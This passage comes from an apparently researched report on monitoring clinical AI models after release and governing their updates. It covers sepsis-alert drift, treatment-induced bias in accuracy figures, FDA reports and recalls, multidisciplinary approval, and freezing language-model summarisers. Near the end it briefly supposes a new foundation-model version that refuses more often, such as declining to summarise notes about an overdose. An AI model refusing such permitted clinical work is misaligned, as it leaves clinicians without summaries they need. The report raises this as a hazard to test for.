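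Averaging scores was part of the problem. When the researchers artificially changed the mix of patients in further experiments, scores averaged over all 14 findings hardly changed, while scores for individual findings moved more. A fixed audit sample can also mislead. Kore and colleagues describe a hospital that has 90% male patients and checks 90 men and 10 women each month. If the hospital later treats mostly women and the model performs worse for women, the monthly audit will give the same result while the true error rate rises.

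The statistical test also missed some changes in the patient mix. With samples of 500 images, it never detected an increase in the share of men. With 4,000 images, it did so only after the researchers had replaced 40% of the sample with men. It detected a shift toward patients aged 18 to 35 when they replaced 5% of the sample, but a shift toward patients over 65 only when they replaced 30%. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference. A small clinic might need months to collect 4,000 X-rays, which would delay any warning.

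A harmful change may also be too small to stand out among the inputs. Suppose a new drug suppresses fever in 100 of the hospital's 1,000 sepsis patients, and the alert misses all 100, whom it would have caught without the drug. Its sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%, but the temperature readings have changed for only 0.5% of the 20,000 admissions. A monitor that compares all this year's patients with last year's would probably miss the change.

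*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, a study of chest X-ray monitoring, addresses what a hospital should do when monitors disagree. A shift in the images may justify only checking the scanner, whereas a fall in confirmed accuracy may justify restricting the model. Another approach is to monitor each prediction separately. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* describes a system that indicates whether a radiologist should have more, less or the same confidence in the AI's result for a given scan. The system doesn't need a confirmed diagnosis, but unnecessary warnings add to the radiologist's workload and may reduce trust in the AI.

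### When treatment makes a good model look wrong

Even prompt and complete outcome data can mislead if the model has influenced the outcomes. TREWS, a sepsis warning system used in American hospitals, estimates the risk of septic shock under ordinary care, and its alerts have led doctors to order antibiotics sooner. If the antibiotics prevent the shock, the alert looks like a false alarm in the record. This distorts monitoring as well as retraining.

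Suppose that in the invented hospital, early treatment prevents half of the 800 patients whom the alert correctly flags from meeting the definition of sepsis. The records then contain 400 flagged cases and 200 missed ones. Sensitivity appears to be 67% instead of 80%, and only 15% of alerts appear correct instead of 30%. A CUSUM would signal a decline even though the model is working as well as before.

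The bias can also hide a real failure. Suppose sensitivity then falls to 70%, and staff stop trusting the alert and no longer treat patients early. All 1,000 patients now develop sepsis, and the alert flags 700 of them. Apparent sensitivity rises from 67% to 70%, so the model seems to have improved.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated how large the bias could be. When a model's alerts raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, its apparent sensitivity was about 40% too low and its apparent positive predictive value about 65% too low, in relative terms, even though the model had not changed. They warn that a hospital could respond to such figures by updating or abandoning an effective model.

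The most direct of the several remedies they discuss is to withhold the model's output for a random selection of patients while it keeps scoring them in the background. This gives an accurate estimate but is hard to justify ethically once clinicians rely on the model and its use is the standard of care. To collect 109 sepsis cases a year this way, the invented hospital would have to hide the alert for about 11% of its patients. The alert would have flagged 87 of the 109. If nurses found 60% of those 87 on their ordinary rounds, staff would fail to recognise about 35 in time. An unnoticed fall in sensitivity to 70% would leave about 40 more patients unrecognised over a year, so the check would do almost as much harm as the failure it was meant to detect. It would be easier to defend for a short period, or for a model whose benefit was still in doubt.

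Tracking patients' outcomes instead doesn't require withholding anything. But after a hospital introduces the alert, deaths from sepsis may fall because of a mild winter, or fail to fall because staff ignore the alert or the treatment is ineffective.

A third remedy is to include the treatment in the prediction model. Ansari and colleagues are sceptical because this works only if the records contain every factor that affects both who gets treated and who falls ill. Doctors also tend to treat the sickest patients, so an ordinary model may learn that treatment is a sign of high risk, which makes the mismatch worse. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* recommends models designed from the start to estimate a patient's outcome under a specified treatment, and ideally trained on data from randomised trials.

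Ansari and colleagues' own solution is to estimate how many cases the alert prevented and add them back. For sensitivity, the correction amounts to

true sensitivity = 1 − missed cases / (recorded cases + prevented cases)

In the example, this is 1 − 200 / (600 + 400), or 80%. The estimate of prevented cases comes from the treatment's effect and how many more patients receive it since the model was introduced. In simulations, the corrected figures for sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value closely tracked the true ones.

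The method depends on a good estimate of the treatment's effect. If the hospital thought that treatment had prevented 200 cases instead of 400, it would calculate a sensitivity of 75% and would not know whether the alert easily met its requirement or was about to breach it. No test can confirm that the estimate accounts for every relevant difference between treated and untreated patients. The method also assumes that the model makes one yes-or-no prediction per patient and influences staff only through its alerts, so it would need adapting for a model like Epic's, which scores each patient repeatedly.

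It may be simpler to monitor only the patients who received no additional treatment. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show that this can be valid if the hospital compares patients with the same predicted risk. In addition, either the records must capture the factors that affect both treatment decisions and outcomes, or any bias from unrecorded factors must stay constant over time. They applied their CUSUM to a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. It raised an alarm for the frozen version during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a continually retrained version stayed well calibrated. But when clinicians trust a model more, they leave fewer high-risk patients untreated, so a decline in the model's performance takes longer to detect.

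In their 2023 paper, Feng and colleagues compared six ways of monitoring a simulated model that predicts unplanned readmissions, where the treatment was a follow-up appointment. The model's predictions became less accurate after the 500th patient. They also tried a simple chart that ignored the effect of treatment, which was the fastest to detect a change that affected everyone but among the slowest in some other cases. Randomising the treatment helped only when the change concerned patients who received the appointment. The method that detected declines most reliably checked for overconfident predictions in any listed group, but its alarms are harder to interpret and may mean only that the model was badly calibrated from the start.

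### What surveillance plans, reports and recalls reveal

Few public documents show that manufacturers use methods like these. The 9% figure that Dolin and colleagues cite comes from a 2024 review of approval documents for 692 AI devices, in which the reviewers found a prospective post-market surveillance study for 62. The figure measures only what appeared in the public summaries, although it is often quoted as the share of devices with a surveillance plan. A manufacturer may monitor a device without mentioning it in the summary. The figure is also getting old. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reported in August 2026 that the FDA had authorised 1,357 AI devices, and that researchers had found only three whose effect on patients' health had been tested before clearance.

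Without active monitoring, regulators depend on people to report problems. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, searched the FDA's adverse event database for reports on 823 AI devices and found 943 from 2010 to 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of these reports. Most concerned either a blood glucose monitor or a system that identifies microbes in laboratory samples. These two products may be no worse than others, since their manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting.

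The reports were often incomplete or misleading. None gave the location of the event, 32% lacked its date, and 73% didn't indicate whether a health professional had reported it. Two reports involved deaths, and both said the device was not to blame. In another case, a heart scan analysis gave a false negative result for a patient with chest pain, but the manufacturer traced the error to a human analyst. The database also doesn't record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate a failure rate.

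A more basic limitation is that each report describes a single event, while a decline in accuracy appears only across many patients. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that predicts an 80% risk of disease for each of 100 patients, of whom 30 have it. Any one patient without the disease is compatible with an 80% risk, but 70 such patients out of 100 show that the device is badly miscalibrated. The invented sepsis alert misses 200 patients a year when it is working normally. If it started to miss 300, nobody could tell from one missed patient whether that case was among the additional 100.

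Passive reporting is better at revealing distinct faults. For example, the FDA's database contains two reports of a monitoring platform that failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. However, finding such reports is laborious. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* notes that the naming system for medical devices has no codes specific to AI. The paper's searches had to be adapted to each country's database, and automated text analysis was not accurate enough to replace reading the reports.

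Recalls happen after somebody has confirmed a serious problem. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 43 of 903 devices (4.8%) had been recalled, a median of 458 days after authorisation. That interval doesn't measure how quickly anyone detected the faults, because nobody knows when most of them began.

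Among the 43 recalled products, the most common problem was how people used the device (12), followed by software faults (11) and wrong output (10). Manufacturers recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. This suggests that better testing before release might prevent some failures, although other differences between the devices could explain part of the gap.

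Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no matching entry in either the FDA's adverse event database or the safety notices of 18 European countries. The researchers matched devices by name and may have missed some entries. Even so, a hospital that relied on these sources would have had no warning about roughly half of the devices that were later recalled.

An earlier study, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found adverse event reports for 5.2% of AI devices and recalls for 5.8%, lower rates than for other devices cleared through the same pathway. AI devices may do less harm, or people may be less likely to notice the harm and connect it with software. In *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, Price thinks that errors by medical AI often go unnoticed. He adds that the regular reporting system does not cover worse performance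 for a particular group or a tool that fits badly into a hospital's routine.

### What would settle the question

The studies above tested monitoring methods in simulations and on old records, so they don't show how long hospitals take to detect a real failure or how many patients it affects in the meantime. Hospitals could begin to find out by publishing, for each failure they discover, when it began, when the first signal appeared, when somebody acted and how many patients the model had scored by then. If the model is frozen, the hospital could use its old records to estimate when the failure began.

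Real failures are too rare and varied to show quickly whether monitoring catches them in time, so hospitals could also hold drills. The invented hospital could take a copy of its monitoring data and change one in eight of the caught sepsis cases to missed ones, which would lower sensitivity from 80% to 70%. The staff who watch the charts would not know when the drill had started. The hospital would then measure how long they took to raise the alarm and whether they found the right cause. It could repeat the drill with a fault that affects only immunosuppressed patients, or with outcomes that arrive a month late, without putting anyone at risk.

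To detect failures in small patient groups, hospitals that use the same frozen version would need to pool their data. Ten hospitals like the invented one would together see 109 immunosuppressed patients with sepsis in under six weeks instead of thirteen months. Pooling would help detect faults in the model itself but would hide local ones. If sensitivity fell from 80% to 70% at only one of the ten hospitals, the pooled figure would drop by one percentage point, and detecting that would take about 10,000 cases, or ten years. Each hospital would still have to monitor its own data feeds and equipment.

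Only a trial could show whether better monitoring protects patients. Researchers could randomly assign hospitals to either a CUSUM with a dedicated team or their usual audits, and compare how many patients were affected by wrong or missing alerts before somebody corrected each fault. The trial would have to be large, because most hospitals would have few serious failures in a year. It should also measure false alarms and the staff time spent on them, since a hospital could detect every failure early by investigating constantly and still be worse off.

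## Who should approve an update

When monitoring shows that a frozen model needs changing, or the manufacturer offers a better one, someone has to decide whether to use the new version in patient care. Supporters of multidisciplinary approval want people with clinical, technical, safety and operational responsibility to decide together. They argue that no single profession knows all the facts on which each safety requirement depends, so an update can improve every technical measure and still make care worse.

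Suppose the manufacturer of the invented sepsis alert offers another update. The new version finds 84% of sepsis cases instead of 80%, sends 55 alerts a week and meets the minimum sensitivity in every listed group. But it gets this accuracy by waiting for the morning blood results, so half of its alerts arrive between 7 and 9 a.m., while the night nurses are handing over to the day shift. Nurses would get about four alerts in those two hours, compared with fewer than one from the old version, which spread its alerts over the day. If they reach a quarter of the morning patients too late, staff will recognise about 83% of sepsis cases in time, down from 92% now and below the 90% the hospital requires.

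A ward nurse could probably predict this problem from the timing of the alerts, which the accuracy figures don't include. MHRA's *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report* similarly warns that retraining or a change in how software connects to other systems can affect clinical outputs in ways that nobody notices at first, because the intended purpose stays the same.

### What each member knows

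Suppose the same update also runs on the manufacturer's server instead of the hospital's. The people around the table would worry about different things:

| Member | What they know best | A question about this update |
|---|---|---|
| Treating doctor | How an alert changes treatment | Does an alert that waits for blood results still come early enough? |
| Nurse who answers the alerts | Workload, handovers and habits on the ward | Who will assess four patients during the handover? |
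| Model developer | The training data and the model's weak points | What does the model do if a blood result never arrives? |
| Clinical safety officer | The hazards and the evidence in the safety case | Which hazards does the new timing make worse? |
| Informatics and security staff | Data feeds, networks and access | Do the alerts stop if the connection fails? |
| Quality or ethics lead | How benefits and harms fall on different groups | Do patients who have no morning blood test lose out? |
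| Patient representative | What patients expect and would accept | Do patients know that their data now leave the hospital? |

The group that approves updates can easily leave out nurses. According to Duke Health's summary of their paper, Michael Cary, Nicoleta Economou and colleagues criticise the US National Academy of Medicine's AI code of conduct for not explicitly representing nurses. Including a senior nursing manager may not be enough, because the person who answers the alerts is the one who knows about the handover.

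Patients can't usually find a fault in a model's test results, but a patient representative could help judge updates that force a choice between groups. The earlier retrained version found 48 more sepsis cases among most patients and 8 fewer among immunosuppressed patients, and no test can determine whether that is fair.

A single reviewer could interview all these people, and for a small update that may be enough. But the reviewer has to know what to ask, and an interview doesn't give the nurse any power to stop the update.

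### Release, authorisation and acceptance

People discussing "approval" often treat three decisions as one. The manufacturer decides to release a version because it meets the product's specification. The regulator decides whether the manufacturer may market it. The hospital then decides whether to use it on its own patients, with its own staff and equipment.

In the example, the manufacturer could release the update in good faith, and a regulator could authorise it because the device still does what the manufacturer declared. But only the hospital knows when its nurses change shifts. If the manufacturer has a predetermined change control plan, the regulator won't examine the update, and the hospital's review may be the first by anyone outside the company.

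According to *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, a 2026 paper on using AI in heart care, vendors may supply updates, but the hospital remains responsible for authorising them locally and should keep its own record of the version in use. Before a model goes live, the hospital's oversight body should also approve a procedure for later updates.

To have a say in whether a model is updated, a hospital must be able to refuse the update. If the manufacturer runs the model on its own server and replaces it for every customer overnight, the hospital may not know about the change until its nurses notice a difference. The purchase contract should therefore require notice of each update, a period in which the hospital can keep the old version, and access to both versions for testing. Manufacturers can reasonably object that supporting many old versions is expensive and that each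 may contain faults they have already fixed. Letting hospitals keep the old version for a fixed period of a few months might suit both sides.

### England's clinical risk standards

England formally divides responsibility for health software in this way. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that DCB0129 covers manufacturers and DCB0160 covers the organisations that use their products. Each standard requires a process for managing clinical risk. The current versions, 4.2 and 3.2 respectively, date from 2018.

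A clinical safety officer reviews the risks and signs off the software as safe to use. At present this officer must be a registered health or care professional. The sign-off gives one clinician a clear role, but the other members listed in the table have no equivalent role.

Both standards apply to updates, so the manufacturer has to assess the risks of a modification and the hospital has to assess them again for its own setting. Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129/0160 standards part 4* (2025) argues that the hospital's duty is too narrow, because it covers changes to the software but not changes in how people use it. Safehand, a consultancy, regularly sees hospitals expand a system from a 10-user pilot to 2,000 users, or move it from ordinary wards to intensive care, while the software stays the same. This gap is serious for a frozen model, since the invented hospital could start using its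 sepsis alert in the new transplant unit without having to reassess it.

Safehand also points out that safety teams can't assess a change nobody has told them about. Some NHS trusts require a formal request for every change to a system or its settings. In others, the safety team has to keep asking colleagues what they are planning. Safehand wants the standards to require a formal procedure for identifying and communicating changes.

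The standards' legal force is also changing. NHS bodies must still only "have regard to" the current versions, but recent legislation allows future versions to impose a duty to comply and to cover IT suppliers. NHS England held 11 focus groups in 2025, then a public consultation on revising the standards. All the groups wanted to keep mandatory requirements, and all identified gaps, including the governance of AI. In the consultation, NHS England asks whether people who aren't registered professionals should be able to become safety officers, and whether the guidance should extend to AI. It also asks whether the standards should apply to medical devices at all. If they didn't, much clinical AI would lose this layer of review unless something replaced it.

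### Hospital oversight programmes

Duke University's hospitals in North Carolina have one of the best-known local programmes, ABCDS (algorithm-based clinical decision support) Oversight. Duke Health says a committee keeps a registry of algorithms and evaluates each one at checkpoints between development or purchase and routine use. One of the programme's four phases is a silent evaluation, according to *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare*. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* reports that the framework covered 52 models when Duke's team published it.

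The committee's membership roughly matches the table above. Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee* lists a vice dean for data science and a chief quality officer as co-chairs. It also lists leaders from nursing and innovation, and the heads of subcommittees for regulation, evaluation, and implementation and monitoring. Duke Health's overview doesn't explain how the committee decides on a new version of a model it has already approved.

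The University of Wisconsin's health system, UW Health, also has a committee, which evaluates models on the system's own data and considers the alarm rate, fairness and cost as well as accuracy. But *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* explains that the committee may skip reviewing an FDA-approved device if the health system can't modify the model and its performance is well known, as with software that looks for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. This saves effort when a device is new, but the manufacturer can still modify the model, and the known performance is then that of an older version. A committee with such an exemption should at least require the manufacturer to report updates, so that the committee can reconsider the exemption.

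National guidance in the United States is looser. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, published in 2025 by the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), doesn't specify who approves an update or what evidence they need. It recommends a formal governance structure that could include executives, clinicians, IT and security staff, safety and compliance specialists, and people who represent staff and patients. It also recommends that hospitals set up channels for vendors to tell them about updates that might call for an unplanned performance check. If a model gets much worse after an update, staff should report it as they would any other safety event.

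The Joint Commission has since launched a voluntary certification based on this work. 24x7's *Joint Commission releases voluntary responsible use AI healthcare certification* reports that it assesses a hospital's governance, monitoring and training but does not certify individual AI tools. A certified hospital could therefore still be using a poor model, though it should be better able to detect the problem.

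### A procedure for one update

None of these programmes publishes a complete update procedure, but a hospital could build one by combining parts of them. The procedure would start with a short change request that states what will change, why, and which safety requirements the change could affect. Anyone who wants to alter the model, its threshold or its use would have to submit one, which would close the gap that Safehand describes.

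Somebody then has to decide whether the request needs the whole group. Manufacturer A in the review of AMLAS convenes its multidisciplinary team only if a change affects the system safety requirements, so whoever makes that judgement has a lot of power. The manufacturer of the sepsis alert might have said in good faith that the new timing affected none of its safety requirements. It would be safer for the safety officer to screen requests with a nurse who uses the alert, and for them to send a request to the full group if either is unsure.

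The members need an evidence pack for the full review. Duke Health's *ABCDS Oversight Fast Track Evaluation of Real World Readiness* (2024) lists useful items, including screenshots of the interface, a training plan, a fact sheet for users and a record of changes to inputs, thresholds or the decisions the tool supports. For an update, the pack also needs to compare the old and new versions on the same patients, with results for each listed group and the time of each alert.

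The hospital can produce much of that comparison in a day by running the new version on last year's stored records, which contain 1,000 sepsis cases. But stored records show every result as if it had arrived on time, so the hospital also needs a silent trial on current patients to see how the model performs on live data. *DEPLOYR*, which describes a system for putting models into Stanford's patient records, reports silent trials of 12 models that predict laboratory results and concludes that such trials are necessary and feasible.

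A four-week silent trial of the sepsis alert would include about 80 sepsis cases, only about eight of them in immunosuppressed patients. If the new version found 67 of the 80, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 74% to 90%. The trial is therefore too small to prove that the model meets its requirements. It is useful mainly for finding faults in the data feed and showing when alerts would arrive, including the rush at 7 a.m.

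The members then decide. Giving each of them a veto protects patients from a problem that only one person understands, but it blocks some good updates. If each of seven members had a 5% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe update, and they judged independently, the group would reject about 30% of safe updates. A hospital can reduce these rejections by requiring anyone who vetoes an update to name the safety requirement at risk and the evidence that would remove the objection. The nurse, for instance, might agree to the update if the hospital provided an extra nurse at handover or the manufacturer changed the timing.

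A veto keeps the old version in use, so it is a safe default only while that version still meets its requirements. If the old version no longer meets them, the group also has to decide how to protect patients in the meantime, usually by restricting the model's use or adding manual checks.

Urgent problems need a faster route. The safety officer and the doctor in charge of the service could together switch the model off, restrict it or return to an earlier approved version, and the full group would review their decision within a week. A newly retrained model shouldn't be approved this way, however urgent the problem, because nobody knows how it will behave and the hospital can protect patients faster by restricting the old one.

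After approval, the hospital could release the update on two of its twenty wards. If these wards are typical, they would receive about 22 alerts in four weeks, half of them around the handover. That is far too few alerts to measure accuracy but probably enough to see whether nurses can respond in time, which the silent trial can't show. The hospital would then extend the update ward by ward.

The decision record should include the version and threshold, the evidence, each member's view, any conditions, and the results that would trigger a rollback. Rejected updates should have the same record, because the manufacturer may propose a similar update a year later.

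### Whether manufacturers' quality systems are enough

Many manufacturers think existing rules provide most of the control that AI devices need. When the FDA asked in 2025 how to measure the performance of AI devices in use, several industry groups urged it not to create a separate framework, as RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports. AdvaMed, a trade association, wanted the agency to rely on the "robust quality management systems" that manufacturers already have. The Medical Device Manufacturers Association listed what these systems require, including collecting feedback, handling complaints and controlling products that don't meet specifications. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, added that manufacturers already analyse device logs and complaints.

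These comments were about monitoring, but the argument applies at least as well to updates. A quality system requires the manufacturer to test each version, document the change and give somebody authority to release it. The manufacturer knows far more about its model than any hospital does, and one thorough review by the manufacturer is cheaper than a thousand by its customers. If every hospital could demand different tests, a manufacturer might also stop offering improvements.

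The argument is strong for the manufacturer's own decision to release an update, and hospitals shouldn't repeat tests that the manufacturer has done well. But a company won't learn from its quality system when a hospital's nurses change shifts. The system also depends heavily on complaints, which rarely reveal a gradual loss of accuracy. RAPS reports that problems with risk management and with the handling of complaints and feedback are among the most common findings in FDA inspections under the new quality regulation. Those inspections cover all kinds of device, and inspectors may look hardest at these areas, but quality systems evidently don't always work as written.

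The American Hospital Association asked the FDA for better reporting of adverse events. It said the agency's system offers only general categories, such as malfunction, injury or death, and has no place for problems specific to AI. Better reports would help a hospital find out whether an update had caused trouble elsewhere before accepting it.

### Hospitals that can't staff a committee

Review by a full committee takes a lot of staff time. If a hospital had 52 models, as Duke did, and updated each one twice a year, it would have 104 updates to review. If seven people spent two hours on each update, the reviews would take about 1,460 hours a year, or most of one full-time job. With monthly updates, they would take about 8,700 hours, or roughly five full-time jobs. Even a large hospital would therefore find it hard to combine frequent updates with full multidisciplinary review.

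Many hospitals do much less than this. In the American Hospital Association's 2023 information technology survey, 65% of US hospitals reported using predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had evaluated them for bias. Hospitals with higher operating margins were more likely to have done so. The survey asked about evaluation in general, so the share that tests every update is probably lower. DiMe's *Beyond Deployment*, an interview with Susannah Rose, a leader in AI governance and research at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, describes most US health systems as lacking the infrastructure and resources for oversight.

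The Joint Commission and CHAI suggest using existing quality, safety and compliance groups rather than expecting every hospital to create a new team. They also suggest checking tools that influence clinical decisions more often than administrative ones. A small hospital could use an existing group for updates too. The person who runs its medication safety meeting could add AI updates to the agenda, and most requests would need only a doctor, a nurse and someone from IT.

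Small hospitals could also share the technical work. A regional group could compare the two versions on pooled data, and each hospital would then have to check only its own data feeds, staffing and workflow. In its consultation, NHS England asks how to support small organisations and how to apply the standards when several organisations use similar technology. Shared review would help with both.

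Software can do part of the screening. Afdideh and colleagues contrast Duke's committee review with their own system, AEGIS, which uses numerical thresholds. Such thresholds can quickly reject a version that fails a known requirement, without a committee meeting. But they would have approved the update with the morning alerts unless someone had already set a limit on alerts per hour.

### Keeping one person accountable

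When seven people approve an update, each may assume that somebody else has checked the difficult part. If patients come to harm, the developer can point to the doctor's approval and the doctor to the developer's tests. The National Commission's model of shared responsibility raises the same concern on a national scale. HSSIB investigates patient safety problems in England, so it often has to work out who was supposed to do what. Its *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations* (2026) supports the model and also stresses the need for "clear lines of accountability".

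The worry is justified, but the hospital can take advice from a group and still make one person responsible for the decision. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* calls for both a named clinical owner and a multidisciplinary body. In the invented hospital, the lead sepsis doctor could sign the final decision, and each member of the group would sign only for the part they had checked. The nurse would confirm that the ward can respond to the alerts, and the IT lead would confirm that the approved version is running. The record would show whether the doctor had released an update over someone's objection.

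The owner also needs real authority. A safety officer who approves updates but can't pay for an extra nurse or delay a contract may be blamed for executives' decisions. The Joint Commission and CHAI want hospital boards to receive regular reports on AI use and its outcomes, which would at least make it harder for executives to say they didn't know.

### Models that a hospital builds itself

When a hospital develops its own model, it decides both whether to release an update, as a manufacturer would, and whether to accept it. The regulator may have no part in either decision, and the developer may even work in the same building as the people who approve the update.

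Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed that Congress create a specific framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use. He thinks these models should be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated. Three experts interviewed for RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* support the plan.

*Addressing the “elephant in the room” of AI clinical decision support* argued in 2022 that regulators couldn't keep up if they reviewed every decision-support algorithm individually. It suggested treating companies that sell a focused device to many customers differently from hospitals and vendors that keep adapting many algorithms for local use. Regulators would oversee those hospitals and vendors as organisations instead of reviewing each algorithm.

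This approach suits updates quite well. A hospital that retrains its own model knows its patients and can compare versions quickly, and applying to the FDA for each change might cost more than the model. But the approach depends on the quality of the hospital's internal review, and academic centres have reputations, grants and sometimes commercial plans that depend on their models. Any framework for these centres should therefore require someone outside the development team to approve updates, and ideally one reviewer should come from another hospital. It should also require a new review if the hospital gives the model to others, since a model that suits one hospital may not suit another.

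### Evidence on joint approval

No study cited here has compared patients' outcomes with and without multidisciplinary approval of updates. The case for it rests on reasoning and examples such as the prostate cancer software, where a mixed team found hazards that an engineer alone might have missed. Duke's 52 models show that a large hospital can run such a programme, but not that it improved patients' outcomes. Published advice on bringing updates into clinical use is also limited. In the review of 25 frameworks that El Arab and colleagues describe, only 52% covered clinical integration, and all the corresponding authors worked in high-income countries.

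Hospitals could easily test whether a wider group of approvers catches faults that developers miss, by recording who raised each objection to an update and whether anyone else had noticed the problem. If the developers' tests had already found nearly every fault, involving the wider group would delay updates with little benefit.

A controlled experiment would give a clearer answer. Researchers could prepare evidence packs for realistic updates, hide a serious fault in some of them, and randomly assign each pack to a mixed group or a single experienced reviewer. If single reviewers found half of the faults and groups found 70%, about 93 faulty packs in each arm would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The researchers would also measure how often groups and single reviewers wrongly rejected sound updates, and how many hours they spent.

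To learn whether joint approval benefits patients, researchers would have to randomise hospitals that receive the same updates from the same manufacturer. Half would use joint approval and half their usual process. The researchers would compare rollbacks, missed cases and how long patients waited for updates that turned out to be better. Most updates do no serious harm, so the trial would need many hospitals, and the researchers would probably be able to measure the effects of delay well before they could detect any difference in deaths.

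## Whether generative models can be frozen and controlled

A group can approve an update only if it knows exactly what will change and when. This is fairly easy to establish for a sepsis alert with one set of parameters and one threshold, but harder for a system built on a large language model, which is trained on a very large body of writing to generate text. Hospitals use such systems to summarise patients' notes or draft letters. The manufacturer often builds them on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company trained and may still control.

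### Fixed parameters, varying answers

A language model generates text by repeatedly calculating a probability for every possible next word or part of a word. The software usually picks one at random, favouring the likelier ones, so the same notes can produce two different summaries even though no parameter has changed. Such a model is frozen, but it doesn't meet the FDA's 2019 description of a locked algorithm, which gives the same result whenever it receives the same input.

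The manufacturer can set the software to pick the most likely word every time. This removes most of the variation, though small rounding differences in the calculations can still change the choice when two words are almost equally likely. The setting doesn't guarantee a correct answer, and a small change in the wording of a nurse's note may still lead to a different summary.

Suppose the invented hospital also uses a language model to summarise patients' notes, and for one patient the summary omits a penicillin allergy in 5% of runs. A tester who runs it once will probably see a correct summary. There is a 36% chance that 20 runs would all be correct, and the tester would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the omission at least once. The safety requirement therefore has to be a rate, such as important omissions in at most 2% of summaries. The nightly check on stored patient records also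 has to compare error rates, because a difference in wording no longer proves that anything has changed.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes tests of this kind that the FDA is considering. Testers would repeat an input, paraphrase it and change its order.

### The layers around the model

Behaviour also depends on everything around the model. Delegates at the MHRA's February 2026 workshop distinguished the foundation model, the rules for using it, the information it receives and its settings, and pointed out that a change in one can indirectly affect the others. A hospital needs a slightly longer list:

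| Layer | How to fix it | Who controls it | What the version record needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | Run a stored copy, or buy access to a dated version | Its developer, unless the manufacturer has a copy | Exact version, and when access ends |
| Settings for choosing words | Save them with each release | Manufacturer | Every value, including limits on length |
| Prompt (the standing instructions) | Save the text | Manufacturer, sometimes the hospital | Full text and any example answers |
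| Reference documents | Use a dated collection | Manufacturer or hospital | Each document's date, and the search method |
| Workflow, tools and safety filters | Save the code and rules | Manufacturer, and the developer for its own filters | Version of each part |
| Patient's notes | Not possible, but the hospital can control the templates | Hospital | Templates, and which notes the system read |
| Display and checking | Fix the layout and the procedure | Manufacturer and hospital | Screenshots, and who must check the output |

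The foundation model is usually the hardest layer to freeze. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the model may determine when a device refuses a request and how it formats its output, while the device manufacturer may know little about how the model works. A new version that refuses more often might, for example, decline to summarise notes about an overdose. The model's developer may also withdraw the old version, so the hospital can't return to it.

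A supplier can update a model without changing its name, so the record needs more than the product name. The hospital should also keep the documents the system retrieved for each summary. Otherwise an investigator who reruns a January case in March may get a different answer only because somebody replaced a guideline in February.

### NHS Safe Summarisation

The workshop considered planned changes to NHS Safe Summarisation, which uses a language model to write structured summaries of patients' notes for clinicians. According to the MHRA, delegates thought that a predetermined change control plan could probably cover prompt refinements and minor workflow adjustments, as long as the manufacturer documents them well and performance stays within agreed limits. They thought that adding trusted documents or policies could be an important improvement but would still need a structured evaluation.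 They considered it riskier to switch to a different version of the foundation model, and thought that this would usually fall outside a plan.

This is reasonable, because the manufacturer can't describe in advance a model that its supplier hasn't built yet. The new version may also respond differently to every prompt and document in the system, so results from the system with the old model are weak evidence about the system with the new one.

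A manufacturer could answer that the plan need only specify the tests, and that any version that passes is acceptable. This works reasonably well for a sepsis alert, because a few numbers cover most of what can go wrong, but a summary can be wrong in many more ways. Delegates suggested measuring hallucination (statements that the notes don't support), omission of relevant facts and misplaced emphasis. Emphasis is particularly hard to test, because a summary can contain every important fact and still lead a doctor to overlook one.

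Clinicians who use the tool can edit the summaries, add information and rate the quality. Delegates doubted that this would remain an effective safeguard, because people may check less thoroughly as they grow familiar with a system. Suppose 4% of the invented hospital's summaries contain an important error. If doctors catch 80% of these errors in the first month and 50% a year later, the share of summaries with an uncaught error rises from 0.8% to 2%, even though no layer of the software has changed. Delegates suggested managing a decline in human checking as a change in its own right. They held manufacturers responsible for designs that support real checking, which seems right, though only the hospital can give doctors the time to do it.

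### How far a small change can move the results

Some published figures suggest that a change to the prompt may not be minor. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of three commercial AI scribes, which draft notes from consultations. The auditors used a language model to check suspected errors in the notes. Changing only that model's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

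Another study they cite tested a prompt meant to stop models from giving confident answers on too little evidence. The prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 percentage points, but it also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model. A prompt that barely affects one model's accuracy can therefore make another far less accurate, which supports the delegates' caution about replacing the foundation model. A plan should also require the full set of tests after any change of prompt, however small.

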